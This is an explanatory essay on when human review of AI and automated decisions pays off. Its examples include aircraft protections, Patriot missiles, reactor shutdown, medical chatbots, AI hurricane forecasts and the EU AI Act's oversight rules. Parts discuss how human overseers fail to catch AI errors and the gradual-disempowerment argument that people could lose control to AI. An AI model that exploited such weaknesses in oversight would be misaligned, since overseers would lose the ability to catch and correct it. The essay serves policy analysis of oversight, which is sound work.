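The formula for a doctor's check compared the errors that review corrects with the errors it introduces. It can also include the stakes and the cost of the reviewer's time:

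net benefit of review per case = *S* × [(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *w*] − *k*

Here *S* is the harm an average mistake does and *k* is the cost of the review. As before, *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

Higher stakes strengthen the case for review if the part in square brackets is positive, because the reviewer's time costs little compared with the harm prevented, but they strengthen the case for removing review if it is negative. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that reviewers correct half of the AI's errors and spoil 4 percent of its right answers. The part in brackets then becomes negative once the AI is right more than about 92.6 percent of the time. A hospital that cares about its patients keeps the reviewer below that accuracy if it can afford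 to, but has a reason to drop the reviewer above it.

The calculation can go wrong if the tests miss a rare kind of failure. At 95 percent accuracy, the reviewers in this example add 1.3 more errors per 100 cases than they remove. Now suppose that the AI also fails in some unforeseen way once in 2,000 cases, that each such failure does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, and that reviewers catch half of them. Review then also prevents harm equal to 2.5 ordinary mistakes per 100 cases, which outweighs the 1.3 it adds. But a trial of 1,000 cases would have a 60 percent chance of containing no such failure, so a hospital could follow the trial evidence carefully and still remove a check that was preventing harm overall.

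The worry about uncounted failures has the strongest support of the four steps in the argument, because both the A330 and the 737 MAX failed in ways that testing had missed. There is also good evidence that some systems built for narrow tasks, such as automatic braking, outperform people, but the evidence for medical chatbots is weaker.

The prediction about where human review would be removed first fits these cases poorly. Implanted defibrillators and the F-16's Auto GCAS never had a review step to remove. In medicine, companies have started with repeat prescriptions, mild acne and plainly normal X-rays, where a mistake usually does little harm. The closest match to the prediction is Utah's decision to include blood thinners and a heart-rhythm drug among the prescriptions that a chatbot may eventually renew without human review.

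### The cases compared

| System | Time for a person to act | Harm if the machine is wrong | What it may do | Can a person cancel it? | How well its own failures are measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Less than a second | Usually slight | One recovery manoeuvre | Yes, at any time | Well in tests; too few flight hours to rule out rare faults |
| Airbus envelope protection | Often none, because the limits always apply | From slight to severe | Limit or reverse the pilot's commands | Only by an obscure procedure | Large fleet record, but flights exposed design faults |
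| Original MCAS on the 737 MAX | About four seconds, by Boeing's assumption | Fatal on two flights | Push the nose down repeatedly | Yes, with the cutout switches | Badly; Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure |
| Automatic emergency braking | A second or two | Usually a jolt, sometimes a crash from behind | Brake | Usually, by steering or accelerating | Badly; crash records do not identify false braking |
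| Patriot in automatic mode | A minute or less | Lethal | Fire at anything it classifies as a threat | Yes, during the missile's short flight | Tests revealed some errors, but the Army did not fix them |
| Implanted defibrillator | Seconds, and the patient may faint | Painful, occasionally lethal | Pace or shock the heart | Yes, with a magnet, if someone is there | Well; trials count unneeded treatment |
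| IDx-DR eye screening | Days or more | Delayed treatment | Give one screening result | Yes, by ordering another examination | One trial of 900 patients |
| Doctronic, planned final phase | Hours or days | Usually slight, fatal for a few drugs | Renew about 190 drugs | Only before the patient takes the drug | Doctors check a sample of 5 to 10 percent |

The harm a mistaken action could cause and how much the machine is allowed to do are better guides to safety than whether people can cancel the action. The crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had cutout switches, and Patriot operators could abort a missile, but people still died. Auto GCAS can only level the wings and pull up, which is seldom dangerous for an aircraft flying normally, whereas MCAS could repeat its mistake until the pilots lost control.

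How well people can measure whether a machine was right to intervene depends partly on what it records. A defibrillator stores the heart rhythm that triggered each shock, so a doctor can judge afterwards whether the patient needed it. Investigators rarely have an equivalent record when a car brakes because of a shadow.

The argument for removing human review because AI outperforms people applies most directly to the two medical systems at the bottom of the table, since a shortage of time cannot justify removing it there.

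### Reactors and nuclear weapons

Engineers let machines shut down nuclear reactors without human permission, while several governments have promised to leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to people. The stakes are high in both cases, so high stakes alone don't decide who should have authority.

A reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as power, temperature and coolant pressure. If enough independent channels, typically two out of four, show a reading beyond its limit, the system releases control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. Under safety rules in many countries, designers assume that operators do nothing useful for the first 10 to 30 minutes of an accident. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency cooling water began flowing automatically, but operators misread the situation and cut it back, and about half the core melted.

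The shutdown system's authority is narrow. It can stop the reactor but cannot start it or raise its power. It also cannot remove the heat that the fuel keeps producing after shutdown. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear launch decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements, and other countries would find it hard to verify that they are being followed.

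Acting on a false alarm is the safer mistake with a reactor but the more dangerous one with nuclear weapons. Shutting down a healthy reactor loses some electricity and puts some strain on the equipment, but failing to shut down a faulty one can contaminate a region. Launching nuclear weapons because of a false alarm starts a war that may kill millions. Waiting can mean losing some weapons to a real attack, but a country with missile submarines can still retaliate.

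The earlier comparison for automatic braking, between the harm from late human responses and the harm from false alarms, also applies to reactor shutdown and nuclear launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that only one reactor alarm in 100 is genuine, operators respond in time to half of the genuine ones, an unneeded shutdown does 1 unit of harm, and a missed danger does 10,000. Relying on operators then leads to an average of 50 units of harm per alarm (0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000) and automatic shutdown leads to 0.99, so the shutdown should be automatic. For a nuclear launch, people should keep the decision even if they would never respond in time, because acting on a false alarm does at least as much harm as missing a real attack, and genuine alarms are extremely rare.

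In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but he could have passed the warning to leaders, who would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

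A government that expects an attack to destroy its leaders and weapons may see waiting as the greater danger. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible after such an attack, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to order the launch. The recent pledges also do not keep AI out of the analysis that leaders see before deciding whether to launch. A president with a few minutes to decide and a screen showing incoming missiles could be in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

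### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center still issue the official forecasts, although an AI model now predicts where storms will go better than they do. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model had beaten the official track forecasts by as much as 30 percent five days ahead. It had also beaten them at most time ranges in 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day cyclone forecasts are, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

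The model did well again in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana.

Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, told the news agency AFP that specialists are now "more important than ever". In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Brown explains that a storm's predicted path can change wildly from one run of an individual model to the next. Specialists decide which models suit a storm and blend them, and they study live data from aircraft and satellites to work out the storm's current structure.

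Lowry adds that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that jumps every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts shifted erratically. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

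Consistency is a reasonable aim, but it may not justify keeping people for long, because software could also smooth out the jumps by averaging several runs. DeepMind's model already feeds into some of the center's blended forecasts, so the specialists have its results and still produce a five-day track less accurate than the model's. If average track error were all that mattered, the center should stop adjusting the model's output.

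The forecasters have better reasons to be cautious about AI predictions of a storm's strength. DeepMind's model has only matched the official intensity forecasts this year, and one of the center's own tools has done better. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well but was worse than a simple historical average at predicting intensity. Someone has to know which model to trust for track and which for intensity. The 2026 track figures also probably come mostly from Pacific storms, since the Atlantic had no hurricane until October.

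Cost also helps explain why people have kept this job. The center issues a limited number of forecasts a day, each affecting many people, so an hour of a specialist's time costs little compared with a needless evacuation. A health system handles huge numbers of prescription renewals, and reviewing each one takes a doctor's time and protects only one patient. In the formula above, *k* is small relative to *S* for a hurricane forecast and large for a routine renewal. Organisations are therefore more likely to drop review where decisions are numerous and routine than where each one affects many people.

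### Whether people catch the errors

Keeping a reviewer is useful only if the reviewer notices mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight. Green found that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. The policies can also cause harm by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and by shifting the blame for its errors to the official who signs off on them.

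The largest body of evidence is less discouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did clearly better than people alone, but somewhat worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on which one that was:

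| Task in one set of experiments | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The same pattern held across the whole collection of experiments. People working with AI outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. If so, human review will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves. But the experiments used older AI and often ordinary volunteers, and they compared overall performance, so they provide little evidence about whether people would catch a rare and dangerous failure.

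An algorithm that outperforms people on average may still do worse than some of them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, cites an experiment in which an algorithm's advice improved people's predictions, but they remained much less accurate than the algorithm itself. It also cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm, possibly because they used information it lacked. A court that stopped all judges from overruling the algorithm would prevent some mistakes but also lose the better decisions of these judges.

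One way to improve review is to get the person's opinion before showing them the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. The simulation recombined more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and colonoscopies. The procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than letting a person decide with the AI's advice.

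The two methods differed in how they settled disagreements:

| | AI right, first person wrong (21% of cases) | AI wrong, first person right (13% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The first person sees the AI's advice and reaches the right answer | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decides and reaches the right answer | 71% | 47% |

Per 100 cases, the person with advice settles about 17.5 disagreements correctly (21 × 0.34 + 13 × 0.80). The second person settles about 21 correctly, as would always accepting the AI's answer. On these averages, using a second person is about as accurate as using the AI alone, and it catches fewer of the AI's mistakes than a person with advice does. That could be a bad trade where the AI's mistakes are rare but lethal. It also requires a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

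Small practical obstacles also make reviewers less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. If a hospital lets doctors approve a result with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it, they will probably approve more results, whatever the quality.

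AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, make the reviewer's job harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely. They also argue that people who supervise AI for long periods lose the skills they need to supervise it. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Their position paper relies largely on evidence from older kinds of automation and other AI tools.

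*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that reviewing general-purpose AI is "conceptually incoherent" for many tasks. An officer can compare a single risk score with other information about a case. But if the AI has done the whole analysis, the officer has to repeat the work to judge it properly, which cancels the time saved.

AI that outperforms people would not necessarily lead to the removal of human review, because checking an answer can be much quicker than producing it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded. An AI assistant that cited its evidence raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by more than a quarter. On one requirement, the balance of the debt,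 they made 62 percent fewer errors. Reviewers can quickly check a balance against the cited evidence, but citations won't show them issues that the AI failed to consider.

### Will competition push people out?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not expect superior AI to take control of society by itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (its ability to change its environment). They accept that capability will probably keep increasing, but they aim to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power rather than rely on those systems to share human values.

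In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in safety-critical work. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of the cases it detected in tests were ones doctors had already identified.

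The sepsis tool is an awkward example for them because it shows why hospitals should adopt such systems slowly, yet these hospitals were already using it when its weakness was discovered.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that review of every decision can last. They predict that the reviewer will become a "rubber stamp" or that the organisation will lose to a less careful rival. They would rely more on audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limits on what a system can access, with people in overall charge. They cite nuclear reactor control, where "tightly scoped automated tools" do the fast work while people keep overall control. The history of Auto GCAS supports their view, since the system's limits protect pilots better than a request for approval could.

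They expect markets and regulators to enforce such controls. They note that among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But crashes on public roads are easy to see, and a company is under less pressure to improve when nobody traces the harm its product causes back to it. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their optimism does not cover systems like Patriot.

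*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts their points about reliability and slow adoption but objects to their using them to play down AI's impact. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* cites an interview in which, on its reading, Narayanan described company heads leaving most big decisions to AI. A chief executive who nearly always follows an AI's advice still has formal control, just as Patriot operators had a formal veto.

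Kulveit et al. (2025) are much more pessimistic. In *Position*, they argue that people could lose influence over society gradually and perhaps irreversibly, even if no AI system tries to seize power. They expect the main cause to be "more competitive machine alternatives to humans" in almost every role, from ordinary work to decision making. Changes in one area would reinforce changes in another. For example, companies that grew rich by replacing people could influence the politicians who might otherwise restrict them.

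Critics question how strong this pressure would be. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) calls the argument one of the smarter ones but questions whether people were ever in control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people have selfish reasons to keep some control, and that the paper it criticizes does not explain in enough detail how competition would overcome them. On this view, the argument is much less convincing if AI systems reliably do what their owners want.

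A newer reply, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, asks whether institutions serve people as well today as the argument assumes. If they do not, they may already be poor at correcting their mistakes. The reply also describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo on how people could delegate more to AI because it is faster, lose the ability to do the work themselves, and then find it harder to resist.

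The apparent loss of skill among Polish colonoscopy doctors and Patriot crews fits part of that chain. But the restrictions on Patriot after the second shooting show that organisations can reverse automation when a failure is obvious. However, a hospital without enough doctors might be unable to reverse it, and might not know that it should.

### What European law requires

The European Union's main law on AI requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to make it possible for them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

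- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Most of the article concerns monitoring and manual override. It requires human review only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities. For other systems, oversight must suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. A hospital could therefore argue that regular audits and a way to stop the software are enough.

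The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the law lists directly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives employment, education and migration as examples. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, including many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can keep selling models already on the market by then without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change.

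The article will also have little direct effect on most of the machines in the table. Aircraft and cars come under their own EU laws, which are supposed to include corresponding requirements later, and the AI law does not cover military systems.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers' duties, when a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause overreliance. A tired doctor who is told about automation bias still has no more time for each case. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to override a system, but not proof that they would do so when the system is wrong. Green proposes a stricter test for governments, under which an agency would have to publish evidence that its human overseers improve the results and get public approval for its plan before using an algorithm.
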